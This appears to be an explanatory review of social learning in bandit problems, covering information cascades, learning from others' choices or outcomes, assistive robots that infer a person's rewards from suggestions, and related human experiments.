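The free-energy method also remained robust when the researchers simulated misread choices by replacing some of the observed choices with another option at random. This may be because the formula squares each option's share of the observed choices. If a teammate always picks A and the observer misreads 20% of its choices, A has a share of 0.8 and each of the nine other options has about 0.02. Squaring turns these into 0.64 and 0.0005, so the hint still points clearly to A. But the teammate looks less decisive, which lowers its Z by about a third and makes the observer a little more likely to rely on itself.

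Misreadings that favored one choice would be worse. If the observer often mistook A for B, it would get a strong hint to try B, and only its own payoffs could correct the error.

Missed choices affect Target-UCB differently because it compares how many times each agent has picked an option. In the earlier example, an observer that recorded only half of the teammate's choices would count 45 choices of A instead of 90. The observer has tried A 60 times itself, so A would lose its margin too. The observer would then compare the two options on their averages alone and pick B without exploring further. As before, dividing the recorded counts by the detection probability corrects this.

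### Judging teammates by one's own payoffs

In *Who to Learn from*, Karimian, Mirzaei and colleagues treat the choice of whom to follow as a separate bandit problem. The observer gives every agent, including itself, a preference score and uses the Boltzmann rule to choose which one to follow. If it picks another agent, it chooses that agent's most frequent option. It then compares the payoff it receives with its average payoff so far. If the payoff is above average, the observer raises the score of every agent whose latest choice was that same option and lowers the other agents' scores. If the payoff is below average, it does the reverse.

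This lets the observer learn about several agents from a single payoff, but it also gives credit to agents that matched by luck. With ten options and 100 random agents, about ten agents match any given choice. In simulations with one expert in a crowd of random agents, the method helped most with 100 options and ten random agents. With ten options and 100 random agents, it did no better than learning alone.

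OUCB did better than Karimian and colleagues' method in a similar crowd, with ten options, 100 random agents and one learner. Random choices largely cancel out when pooled. If the learner always picks the best option, that option gets about 10.9% of all choices and every other option 9.9%, and this small lead becomes visible over many rounds. But with 100 options, Karimian and colleagues' method had lower regret than OUCB. They also note that, according to the paper that introduced OUCB, its performance depends heavily on two settings that need tuning.

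Pooling therefore keeps an observer from being misled by teammates who choose at random, but not by teammates who agree on something the observer dislikes. The second kind is probably more common, since people with similar jobs or habits often share preferences that a newcomer doesn't.

### Teammates who want something slightly different

For these methods, a teammate only needs to have the same favourite as the observer to be useful. Two people who like the same restaurant best can safely copy each other, even if they rank the other nine in opposite orders.

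A careful observer has the most trouble with a teammate whose favourite is the observer's second-best option. A teammate with opposite tastes is easier to detect, because the observer quickly learns that a very bad option is bad. But an option that gives a reward 70% of the time looks excellent until the observer has tried the one that gives a reward 90% of the time, and the more the observer follows the teammate, the longer that takes. In the free-energy tests, the observer often followed a teammate of this kind in the early rounds, even when a perfect teammate was also present, and stopped once it had confidently identified the best option.

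With Target-UCB, the observer makes no such judgment about the teammate. The observer's own averages gradually outweigh the hint, but whenever the teammate has again chosen its favourite option more often than the observer has, that option regains some of its margin. A teammate with different tastes therefore keeps influencing where the observer explores.

The free-energy method does less well when every teammate's favourite is wrong for the observer, although it still did much better than Target-UCB and OUCB. The researchers suggest that the observer could mix several candidate policies instead of following only the one with the best score. They also point out that the observer learns nothing from teammates it has rejected, even though a teammate that reliably picks the observer's worst option shows it what to avoid.

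## Can a group that sees only actions settle on the wrong option?

In the tests of the free-energy method, only one agent watched the others. When everyone watches everyone else, a choice may just repeat earlier ones, and a whole group can copy a mistake. In 1992, Banerjee described how this happens, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

### How a cascade starts

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a simple model. People choose between A and B one after another. One option is better for everyone, and at first each is equally likely to be the better one. Each person gets a private signal about which is better and sees all earlier choices, but not the outcomes or anyone else's signal. Suppose signals are right 70% of the time and people toss a coin when their evidence is evenly balanced.

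Say A is better. The first person follows their own signal, so the second can tell what that signal was. If the second person's signal agrees with it, they make the same choice. If it conflicts, the two signals cancel out and they toss a coin. The possible results are:

- both choose A, with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595
- both choose B, with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195
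- they choose differently, with probability 0.21

After two choices of A, the third person picks A whatever their own signal is. The two choices multiply the odds in favour of A by 0.595 / 0.195 = 3.05, while a signal for B divides them by only 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. The fourth person knows this, so they learn nothing from the third choice and are in the same position as the third person. Every later person also picks A regardless of their signal, which is called an information cascade.

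Two choices of B start a wrong cascade in the same way. If the first two people choose differently, their signals cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. In the long run, the probability of a correct cascade is therefore 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195) = 0.753, and about a quarter of groups settle on the wrong option.

A person who ignored everyone else would be right 70% of the time, so watching the others adds only about five percentage points. If people could see each other's signals, the majority of 11 signals would be right 92% of the time. The group has enough information to choose well, but people's choices reveal little of it.

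If 100 people in a row choose A, an observer who infers rewards by treating their choices as independent signals will calculate odds of more than 10³⁶ to 1 that A is better. The correct odds are about 3 to 1, because only the first two choices contain any information.

### Small changes with large effects

Cascades are easy to break because they are based on little evidence. If someone publishes one more 70% signal favouring B, the odds in favour of A fall from 3.05 to 1.31. The next person with a private signal for B will then choose B.

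Better information can make the group worse off. Suppose the first person's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone knows it. The second person and everyone after them then always defer to the first, so the group is right 71% of the time instead of 75%.

Overconfidence can help the group. If the second person always trusts their own signal over the first person's choice, and the others know this, the first two choices reveal both people's signals, and the probability of a correct cascade rises to about 81%. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that people normally choose what is best for themselves, without considering what later people could learn from their choices.

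Having more options can also reveal more of what people know, but a few extra options may not be enough. Suppose people can also split their time evenly between A and B, and the penalty is the square of the share of time they spend on the worse option. The first person expects a penalty of 0.3 from following their signal and 0.25 from splitting their time, so they split it whatever the signal. Everyone else does the same, so nobody learns anything from others' choices. In a version of this model with many possible splits, almost everyone ends up at or near the right choice.

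### Signals of unlimited strength

A cascade starts when the public evidence outweighs the strongest signal anyone could have. This never happens if signals have no upper limit on their strength, even if very strong ones are rare. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) showed that, in that case, a group whose members share the same preferences eventually settles on the right option.

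This can take a very long time, and for some distributions of signals the expected wait is infinite. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no data could show whether strong signals are extremely rare or never occur. If getting private signals takes even a little effort or money, people eventually stop getting them and learning stops anyway.

If private evidence can be arbitrarily strong, a single dissenter can overturn a long run of identical choices. In an example from Ohio State University's lecture notes on Smith and Sørensen's *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, many choices of A have made people 99% sure that A is better. If the next person picks B, the probability that B is better jumps from 1% to 67%, because only someone with very strong evidence would have picked B.

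That jump depends on an accurate record. If everyone shares a record and knows that 1% of the choices in it are misread, the same choice of B raises the probability from 1% to only about 3%, because a misreading is a likely explanation for the surprising choice. The group still learns the truth eventually, but it can no longer learn as much from one person.

### When people want different things

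In the cases so far, everyone wants the same option. Smith and Sørensen found that when people's preferences differ, learning can stop in another way, which they call confounded learning.

In the lecture notes' example, 70% of drivers are going to Houston and 30% to Dallas, and they can take a high road or a low road. In one state of the world, the high road is right for Houston and the low road for Dallas. In the other state, the roads are reversed. Later drivers see which road earlier drivers took, but not their destinations.

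Suppose the two groups also differ in how sure they need to be before taking the high road. At some point in the sequence, the shares taking it might be:

| Drivers | If the high road is right for Houston | If the high road is right for Dallas |
|---|---|---|
| Houston (70% of drivers) | 90% | 75% |
| Dallas (30% of drivers) | 30% | 65% |
| All drivers | 72% | 72% |

Both groups use their private signals, but their responses cancel out. The share of drivers on the high road is the same in both states, so nobody learns which road is right, however many cars go by. An observer who knew each driver's destination could still learn, for example by checking whether Houston drivers take the high road 90% or 75% of the time.

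Beliefs that start near a point of confounded learning can settle there. Confounded learning requires groups with opposed preferences, and it occurs only in exceptional cases when there are more than two options and no limit on how strong signals can be.

### Watching one another repeatedly

In a team, people usually choose many times and keep getting new information. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2023), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, study how fast agents learn when they get a new private signal in every round and see their neighbours' past choices. All the agents eventually learn which option is best. Their speed of learning is r if the probability of a mistake in round t shrinks roughly as e^(−rt).

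If n agents shared their signals, they would learn n times as fast as one agent alone. When they see only choices, their speed can't exceed twice the log-odds of the strongest possible signal, however large the network. With two options and signals that are right 90% of the time, a lone agent's speed is about 0.51 and the limit is 2 log 9, or about 4.4. A network of 1,000 agents therefore learns less than ten times as fast as one agent and loses at least 99% of its information.

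The proof works by contradiction. If agents learned faster than the limit, they would eventually find their neighbours' choices so reliable that they would ignore their own signals. Their choices would then stop adding information, and learning could not continue at that speed. The result requires a chain of observation from every agent to every other, and it concerns the long run. Huang and colleagues also calculated the first ten rounds for agents in a line who see only the neighbour on each side. These agents also learned slowly, and did worse than a group of five who shared their signals.

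The limit still applies if agents see each other's choices only occasionally, even at random times, as long as the gaps between observations never exceed some fixed length.

An agent can learn much faster if it watches all the others and they see nobody. The others' choices are then independent of one another, so the observer's speed of learning grows in proportion to their number. The others still learn only as fast as they would alone.

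*The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) shows that even if a planner chose everyone's strategy, the slowest learner's speed would still have an upper limit that doesn't depend on the size of the network, so selfishness isn't the problem. An agent can reveal a signal only by letting it affect a choice, which sometimes means making the wrong choice. The planner can still help agents learn faster than they would alone. If everyone sees everyone else's choices, agents can follow their own past signals when these are decisive, and otherwise copy the previous round's most popular choice. In a large enough group, this brings every agent's learning speed close to the limit.

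### Groups that also see outcomes

A group that sees outcomes as well as choices can still settle on the wrong option if it explores too little. If everyone picks the option with the higher average reward so far, the group can get stuck just as a single agent can. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, each gives 0 otherwise, and the group has tried each once. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, A has given 0 and B has given 1, and nobody ever tries A again.

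Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) prove in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* that a group can still settle on the worse option when each person makes several choices and can benefit from their own exploration. In their model, people arrive one after another, and each sees every earlier choice and outcome and makes a fixed number of choices. There is always some probability that the group gives up on the better option after a limited number of tries, because people explore only as much as is worthwhile for their own few choices. The group's expected regret therefore grows in proportion to time.

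Seeing the full history matters for this result. It is still an open question what happens when people see only part of it, even if each person makes just one choice.

### Outcomes without choices

People sometimes see others' outcomes but not the actions that led to them. In *Learning from Others' Outcomes*, Wolitzky (2018) gives the example of farmers who can see their neighbours' harvests but not how much fertiliser they used. A study in western Kenya found that maize farmers could raise their net income by about a quarter by cutting their fertiliser from one teaspoon per plant to half a teaspoon.

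Suppose crops fail 10% of the time with a full teaspoon, and either 20% or 30% of the time with half a teaspoon, depending on the soil. The saving from using half justifies the extra risk if the failure rate is 20%, but not if it is 30%. Each farmer sees a random sample of other farmers' harvests before choosing.

If everyone chose correctly, crops would fail more often when half a teaspoon of fertiliser was the right choice (20%) than when it was the wrong one (10%). A failed harvest would then be evidence for using less fertiliser. But at the start, when farmers know little and choose the same way in both cases, a failed harvest is evidence against using less.

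The farmers could only get from one situation to the other by passing through a point where failures were equally common in both cases. New farmers would then learn nothing from harvests and would go by their initial opinion, which in this model favours half a teaspoon. They would all adopt it, and failures would again be evidence against it.

Larger samples don't solve the problem. As the samples grow, the share of farmers using half a teaspoon when it is right approaches twice the share using it when it is wrong. If the shares were 80% and 40%, for example, crops would fail 18% of the time in both cases. If farmers could also see how much fertiliser their neighbours used, they could check how often crops failed with half a teaspoon.

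Innovations that improve outcomes, such as a seed with higher yields, don't have this problem. Wolitzky shows that people adopt them correctly if they see enough outcomes and have enough time. Successes are more common when this kind of innovation works, and people interpret them correctly from the start.

In *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes* (Danenberg and Wolitzky, 2026), people with private signals choose in turn. In one example, the right option succeeds three quarters of the time and the wrong one a quarter of the time. Later people see the successes but not the choices. When the public evidence is evenly balanced, people are equally likely to choose correctly whichever option is better, so a success gives no evidence about which option is better.

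Whether a group gets stuck there depends on how strong the private signals are. If no signal can move a person from 50% to more than about 70% sure that either option is better, the group almost always learns which one is. If signals can be stronger, it may stay stuck. People with weak signals mostly follow the public evidence, so others can guess what they chose and learn from the result, which is harder when signals are strong. In the fertiliser model, by contrast, well-informed farmers at the start can help the group learn.

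### When missing some choices helps

In the cascade model, the group loses information because people see each other's choices too early. Suppose the first 11 people chose without seeing what the others did, but everyone after them could see those 11 choices. The first 11 would each follow their own signal and be right 70% of the time. Later people could copy the majority of the 11 and be right at least 92% of the time, compared with 75% in an ordinary cascade.

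Random gaps in observation can have a similar effect. In *Don't Believe Everything You Hear; Preserving Relevant Information by Discarding Social Information*, Salge and Polani (2014) simulated ten agents searching ten locations for a treasure. Each turn, an agent visits one location and finds out whether the treasure is there. It may see where the others go, but not what they find. An agent that finds the treasure is replaced by a new one that knows nothing.

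When the treasure stayed in one place, seeing every visit was extremely useful, and about 99% of visits found it. Salge and Polani then gave the treasure a 1% chance of being moved each turn, and the agents allowed for this in their beliefs. The results now depended on how many of the others' visits each agent saw:

| Share of others' visits seen | Share of visits that found the treasure |
|---|---|
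| None | 18% |
| 30% | 32% |
| 50% or more | About 10%, the same as chance |

The information in the agents' choices also peaked when agents saw 30% of visits. At that level, one visit carried about 0.45 of the 3.3 bits needed to know the treasure's location exactly. Once agents saw more than 60% of visits, their choices carried no information.

With full observation, all ten agents kept visiting the same location, which was usually empty. An agent that found nothing there could not permanently rule it out, because the treasure might have moved. It then saw the nine others go there and treated each visit as independent evidence, although they were all copying one another. At 30% observation, an agent saw fewer than three of the others' visits per turn on average, so its own findings had more influence on where it went next. The agents then searched different places, so their choices gave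 one another useful information.

When the others saw 30% of visits, a single agent also did best at about 30%, so no agent had a reason to watch more closely. Salge and Polani therefore suggest that agents could deliberately ignore some of what they see, though the best share of visits to observe depends on the task and probably falls as the group grows.

Failing to see some choices helped these agents partly because they misinterpreted the choices they did see. An agent that recognised copying could give repeated choices less weight instead of ignoring some at random, but Salge and Polani considered the exact calculation nearly impossible. The agents were also equally likely to miss a visit to any location. If visits to one location were easier to see than visits to the others, the agents might all choose that location even when they saw few visits overall.

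Groups of language models can herd too. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves this for a mathematical model in which they act in turn.

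## Can a partner help when it sees little or nothing of the reward?

In the groups described so far, people watched one another for their own benefit. A partner can also choose on someone else's behalf. For example, a robot might tidy a desk for a person who hasn't yet worked out how they like it arranged. The person finds out how good each arrangement is, while the robot sees only what the person asks for next.

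Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, treat this as a bandit problem for two. Each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an option.
2. The robot picks the option that they try, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees the outcome, but the robot does not.

### Copying the most frequent suggestion

Suppose the person already knows the rewards and suggests the best option more often than any other, with the same probabilities in every round. The robot can then do what the free rider did and copy the most frequent suggestion so far. Chan and colleagues prove that its expected regret never exceeds

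Σ (μ\* − μᵢ) / (√f\* − √fᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the worse options, μ\* and f\* are the best option's reward and its share of the suggestions, and μᵢ and fᵢ are the same for option i. If the rewards of A and B are 0.6 and 0.4 and the person suggests A 73% of the time, the limit is about 1.8. The person would lose that much in 33 rounds alone.

Copying can fail if the person is still learning. Suppose the person knows that A always gives a reward of 0.5, but doesn't know that B gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. They suggest B first, then always suggest the option with the higher average reward so far. With probability 0.2, B gives 0 on the first try, and the person suggests A next. If the robot breaks ties in favour of the latest suggestion, the pair tries A. The person then keeps suggesting A because they learn nothing more about B, and the pair permanently gets 0.3 less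 per round, on average, than B would give. Early bad luck can therefore affect all of a learner's later suggestions, whereas an informed person's mistakes average out over time.

The robot can prevent this by exploring on the person's behalf. It keeps trying every option, at longer and longer intervals, and the rest of the time picks the option the person has suggested most often. The person's averages then approach the true rewards, and the share of rounds spent exploring shrinks to zero. Chan and colleagues prove that the average regret per round also shrinks to zero, as long as the person suggests the option with the best average so far more often than any other.

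### Suggestions that reveal outcomes

Someone who learns badly alone may be easy to help. A person who follows win-stay lose-shift suggests the option just tried if it paid 1, and switches to another at random if it paid 0. If A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, this person would choose B 40% of the time when alone, however long they continued. But a robot that receives the suggestions can infer every outcome from them. After the pair tries A, the person suggests A again if it paid 1 and B if it paid 0. The robot can therefore use the suggestions as a record of payoffs rather than as advice. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can do as well as the best possible single learner that sees its own payoffs.

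The person could also suggest A after every payoff of 1 and B after every payoff of 0, whichever option they had tried. This would be useless for choosing between the options but would signal the payoffs just as clearly. Both codes require the robot to know the rule, but they are less sensitive to misread suggestions. With two options, misreading 10% of win-stay lose-shift suggestions would make average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 look like 0.58 and 0.42, which slows the robot's learning but keeps the options in the right order.

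A general limit applies to every kind of learner. Suppose each of N options is equally likely to be the best, and the robot picks a wrong one in round t with probability at most f(t). The suggestions up to that round must then contain at least

(1 − f(t)) log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which option is best. With four options and a 10% error rate, this is 0.8 bits, out of the 2 bits needed to name the best option. With only two options the formula never rises above zero, so it places no limit on the choice between A and B. That information has to come from the outcomes, so the robot must also let the person experience each option often enough.

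### Tests with simulated learners

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas with four options over 50 rounds. Each option paid 1 with a fixed probability, drawn at random, and 0 otherwise. They trained a neural network as the robot for each of several kinds of simulated person:

- an epsilon-greedy learner, which picks at random 10% of the time
- a win-stay lose-shift learner
- a Thompson sampler
- a noisy UCB learner, which earlier researchers had used as a model of human choice
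- a learner that follows the Gittins index, a nearly optimal method for this problem
- an informed person, who knows the best option but sometimes picks at random

With help, win-stay lose-shift had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner without help. Chan and colleagues attribute the difference to imperfect training of the robot. The robots also helped the other three learners that had room to improve, but made the Gittins learner slightly worse.

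Learners whose first five suggestions carried more information about the best option generally had lower regret with help (correlation −0.82). Less random learners were easier to help. Some of this correlation may have another cause, since the Gittins learner was among the most informative and also needed the least help.

The next test paired each robot with learners it had not been trained for. The table shows how much the robot changed the total reward over 50 rounds:

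| Actual learner | Robot trained for this learner | Robot trained for an epsilon-greedy learner | Robot trained for an informed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Noisy UCB | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

Assuming that the person was informed did harm in every case but one. Training the robot to help a person who was still learning could also do harm if the training used the wrong learning rule. A robot trained for Thompson sampling left the epsilon-greedy learner worse off by 2.18. The robot trained for epsilon-greedy learners was the safest choice, since it helped all four learners that had room to improve.

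Win-stay lose-shift works well in large part because a bad suggestion doesn't reduce the reward if the robot ignores it. In another version, the robot either chose for itself or let the person choose, and saw the person's choice only in the second case. Signalling through a bad choice then reduced the reward, and win-stay lose-shift lost much of its advantage. The trained robot first tried the options evenly so that the person could learn about them, then let the person choose for a while, and finally stuck with what seemed to be the person's favourite. A robot trained for an informed person skipped the first stage.

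A partner that can't choose for the learner may still be able to pay the learner to explore. In *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024), the partner, called the principal, sees which option the learner picks but not the learner's payoff. The learner picks the option with the highest sum of average payoff and bonus, so a large enough bonus can make it try any option.

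All the people in Chan and colleagues' experiments were programs, and they name more realistic models of people as future work.

### Missing successes without knowing it

A partner that sees only some of the outcomes can underestimate rewards if it doesn't know which outcomes it missed. Suppose a robot counts satisfied customers, but its sensor registers each one only with probability p, and the robot records everyone else as dissatisfied. An option with reward μ then appears to have reward pμ.

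If p is the same for every option, the ranking doesn't change. With p = 0.5, average rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 look like 0.4 and 0.3. Because the gap is half as large, a UCB learner needs about four times as many tries as it would with a perfect sensor before it mostly stops choosing the worse option. If the robot knew when its sensor had failed, it could leave those rounds out and would need only about twice as many.

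If p differs between options, the ranking can reverse. Suppose the sensor registers half the successes of A but 90% of those of B, perhaps because people who like A tend to leave quietly:

| Option | True reward | Successes registered | Apparent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 50% | 0.40 |
| B | 0.6 | 90% | 0.54 |

More data only makes the robot more confident that B is better. If the robot knows the rates, it can correct this by dividing by them, as with missed choices. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (2017) studies a general version in which, for each option, a known function links the true reward to the average feedback.

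Missing outcomes do far less harm when the robot knows they are missing, even if they are more common for one option than another. If the robot knew when its sensor had failed, the remaining outcomes would still average 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that when gaps are known, the regret bound is multiplied only by the square root of the average of 1/γ, where γ is the share of outcomes that the agent registers for each option. With shares of 50% and 90%, the bound rises by about 25%.

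### Following the better-informed partner

Missed successes can also prevent partners from coordinating. Bıyık, Lalitha and colleagues (2021), in *Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams*, study two agents that choose at the same time and share a reward that depends on both choices. Each agent sees what the other chose but registers successes only with its own fixed probability, and doesn't know when it has missed one. In one of their simulations, the chances of success were:

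| | Follower picks A | Follower picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader picks A | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Leader picks B | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each agent can run UCB on all four combinations and play its own part of the one it wants to try. If both agents register everything, they make identical calculations and always agree. But if they miss different successes, one may aim for A and A while the other aims for B and B. They then play a mixture that neither wanted, and may do so again in the next round. In simulations, the regret of such teams grew in proportion to time, and the same happened with Thompson sampling.

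Bıyık and colleagues solve this by giving the agents different roles. The agent that registers more successes leads:

- The leader runs UCB on all the combinations, as before, and plays its part of the one with the highest total.
- The follower predicts the leader's next choice by drawing one at random from the leader's last W choices. It then runs UCB only on the combinations that include the predicted choice, and plays its part of the best one.

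As the leader settles on an option, the follower predicts that choice more accurately and learns which of its own options goes best with it. The leader doesn't predict the follower, which keeps the two from endlessly adjusting to each other.

Bıyık and colleagues prove their theorem for a leader that makes every choice twice and a follower that expects the leader to repeat its last choice. The follower then predicts correctly in at least half of the rounds, and the team's regret grows only with log T. The main terms in the bound have the form log T / (p²Δ²), where Δ is a gap between rewards. The theorem uses the leader's p throughout, but the proof in the appendix uses the follower's p for the follower's choices. The proof's version seems right, since the follower makes those choices from its own record. In simulations, the leader didn't need to repeat its choices.

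The follower uses the leader's choices only to predict the leader's next choice, not as evidence about rewards. If the follower missed successes more often for some combinations than for others, it could misrank its own options for a given leader choice. It would then keep playing the wrong option whenever the leader made that choice, even if the leader registered every success. The theorem rules this out by assuming that each agent's p is the same for every combination.

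### Partner-aware robots with real people

In the main experiment, 58 people stacked burgers with a robot. The person chose whether the patty or the cheese went on first, and the robot chose whether tomatoes or lettuce came next. Each kind of burger satisfied customers with a fixed probability. The person saw every satisfied customer, but the robot registered only half of them. Each person made 20 burgers with a partner-aware robot and 20 with one that ran ordinary UCB. Because of the pandemic, only the first five participants worked with a physical robot, and the others used an online interface.

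| Result over 20 burgers | Partner-aware robot | Ordinary UCB robot |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, all 58 participants | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Satisfied customers | 13.5 | 12.7 |
| Regret, 19 AI researchers | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Regret, 39 other participants | 3.1 | 4.1 |

The differences between the robots in regret and satisfied customers were statistically significant, but the gain was modest, at fewer than one extra satisfied customer in 20. Participants noticed a larger difference in how the robots behaved. To test a burger it had seldom tried, the ordinary robot kept choosing the same ingredient until the person went along. Participants rated it more insistent on bad burgers and said it more often kept them from making the burger they wanted.

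Twenty burgers is a short test, and each robot had already made 20 with a simulated partner to get past the early exploration. In a longer online study, 24 people played 50 games of 1,000 rounds each. The person chose the row of a 2 × 2 grid of slot machines, and a program chose the column. The program registered 40% of the wins. People won about 75% of rounds with the partner-aware program and 71% with ordinary UCB, and 23 of the 24 had lower regret with the partner-aware one. On average, though, the participants thought they could have won more playing alone.

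The logarithmic guarantee assumes that the leader uses UCB, so it doesn't cover human leaders. Earlier research had found that people's choices in bandit problems look more like a "knowledge gradient" strategy, which treats each choice as the last chance to explore. When Bıyık and colleagues simulated such a leader, the team's regret grew in proportion to time even with a partner-aware follower, though the people in their studies often did better than the simulation.

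### Teams that agree on signals beforehand

Partners who can plan together before they start can use their choices as messages. *Optimal Cooperative Multiplayer Learning Bandits with Noisy Rewards and No Communication* (Chang and Lu, 2023) studies teams whose members see everyone's actions but can't talk to one another after they start. Each member receives a separate payoff. For a given combination of actions, the members' payoffs have the same average but vary independently.

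The team members agree beforehand on an order for trying the combinations, such as AA, AB, BA, BB, and cycle through it. Each member keeps an interval around each combination's average payoff that very probably contains that combination's true reward. Suppose AA is next, but the first member's interval for AA lies entirely below its interval for BA. That member plays B instead of A. The others recognize the deviation as a signal, and everyone removes AA from the list. Chang and Lu prove that the team's regret grows only with log T, as it would for a single learner.

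Xu, Nguyen and Chang (2026), in *The Price of Decentralization in Top-K Arm Identification*, use the same signal to find the best few combinations and calculate what each kind of missing information costs. The simulation in the table had two members and 24 combinations:

| What each member sees | Extra time needed in theory | Rounds needed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The team's shared payoffs, but not the others' actions | None | About 85,000 |
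| Its own payoffs and everyone's actions | A small amount that grows with the log of the team's size | About 85,000 |
| Its own payoffs only | Four times as long | About 1,300,000 |

The signal can also spread mistakes, because the whole team drops a combination if one member wrongly decides that it is bad. In a simulation with five members, 243 combinations and a limit of 24,000 rounds, teams that used the signal gave a wrong answer 98% of the time. Teams whose members saw only their own payoffs were wrong 65% of the time, because they kept trying every combination. With shared payoffs, teams were wrong at most 7% of the time.

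Misread actions cause the same problem. Xu and colleagues note that a single misreading could make the team drop a good combination, and suggest repeating each signal. If each member misread 1% of the team's actions, it would see about 850 false signals in 85,000 rounds. If the team instead tried each combination three times in a row and dropped it only after at least two deviations, each member would still see about eight false signals. With five tries and at least three deviations, it would usually see none. If only one member saw a false signal, its list would no longer match the others', and the team would lose coordination.

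When the options form a continuous range, an action can encode a number. In Parada, Zhao and Chang (2026), *Coordinating the Unknown Lipschitz Constant in Multiplayer Bandits*, the members have to divide the range into the same grid. How fine the grid should be depends on how sharply the reward can change between nearby options, and they don't know this. Each member samples a region several times and uses its last action there to report its average payoff. For example, if the region runs from 20° to 30° and the average is 0.62, the member chooses 26.2°. The others decode the number, so everyone can pool the team's results and arrive at the same grid.

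This works only if the members can read actions precisely. In the example, an error of half a degree changes the reported average by 0.05. Parada and colleagues didn't test this step in their simulations, because they pooled the payoffs directly. Chang and Lu also tested their method only in simulation, as did Xu and colleagues.

*Learning from My Partner's Actions* (Losey, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses roles instead of a code. Two robots carry a table, and each can see obstacles that the other can't. If one pulls to the left, it may have seen an obstacle, or it may be reacting to something the other robot did. To remove this ambiguity, one robot acts as the "speaker" and responds only to what it sees, while the other acts as the "listener" and draws conclusions from the speaker's movements. They have to swap roles regularly, because a permanent speaker never learns what its partner sees.

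For a simple class of control problems, Losey and colleagues prove that misread movements leave the team's average behaviour unchanged if the errors average to zero. They also prove that a speaker should never act more randomly than a member of a fully informed team, and should often act less so. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that less random learners are easier to help. In a simulated game and in tests with two physical robots, teams that alternated roles did almost as well as teams that exchanged messages.

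### Helping someone who knows what they want

Helping is easier when the person already knows the goal and only the assistant has to learn it. Even then, the person's actions both earn reward and give the assistant information about what to do. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this problem in which the person's goal can change every round. The assistant sees the person's action and the resulting reward, but not the goal.

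With few actions and many wishes, the pair has to find a good code, and the number of possible codes grows exponentially. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give both partners efficient learning methods that, in the long run, earn the pair at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of fixed strategies would have earned. The researchers also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a class of problems that most computer scientists believe to be hard turns out to be easy. Agreeing on a shared code beforehand makes learning faster but doesn't raise the 63% guarantee. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the pair may do much better on particular tasks.

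Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant for the building game Minecraft that has to infer which house a person wants from the blocks they place and break. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The assistant predicts both the person's next actions and the goal, and uses these predictions to plan its own actions. In tests with a simulated person, the assistant cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house completed from 71% to 80%.

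The assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions in a test with 16 real people, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It learned from corrections too. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one extra block, it worked out the right height and removed the rest. The participants could see the house they were supposed to build, so the assistant never had to help them find out what they liked.

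## What do experiments with people show about seeing choices without outcomes?

Many experiments show that people can learn from choices whose outcomes they don't see. Researchers have to give people the same task with and without visible outcomes to find out how much seeing the outcomes adds.

*A decision task in a social context* (Nedic, Tomlin and colleagues, 2012) tested people in groups of five on four tasks, each with two options, A and B. Participants always saw their own payoffs. Depending on the condition, they also saw the other four members' choices, their payoffs, both or neither. Seeing the others' payoffs improved performance in some tasks and harmed it in others.

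Tomlin, Nedic and colleagues (2013), in *The Neural Substrates of Social Influence on Decision Making*, describe what appears to be the same experiment. In it, 115 people in 23 groups played six games of 150 choices each while lying in brain scanners. Nobody's choices affected anyone else's payoffs. There were six tasks and four conditions, so only about six groups played each combination. That is a small sample, because five people who watch one another aren't independent cases.

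### Why other people's rewards can mislead

In these tasks, a player's payoff depended on how often they had picked A in their last 20 choices, and none of the players reported noticing this. The payoffs in one task might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Share of A in the last 20 choices | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Average payoff at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
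| 50% | 25 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 100% | 70 | 90 | 70 |

A player who picks A 50% of the time finds that B pays twice as much and starts picking B more often. If A pays more than B when A's share of choices is below 20%, the player returns to 20%, which is called the matching point because both options pay the same there. Always picking A would earn 70, but the player would first have to accept a run of low payoffs. *A simple decision task in a social context*, a preliminary report by Nedic, Tomlin and colleagues, notes that most people in such tasks settle near the matching point and only a minority find the best strategy. In other tasks, the matching point was also the best strategy.

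The preliminary report also suggests that players might explore more when they see someone else earning more. That would help a player who is stuck at 20% in the example, but harm one who is already doing as well as possible. This could explain the mixed results, although the researchers proposed it as a modelling assumption before they had analysed the data on rewards.

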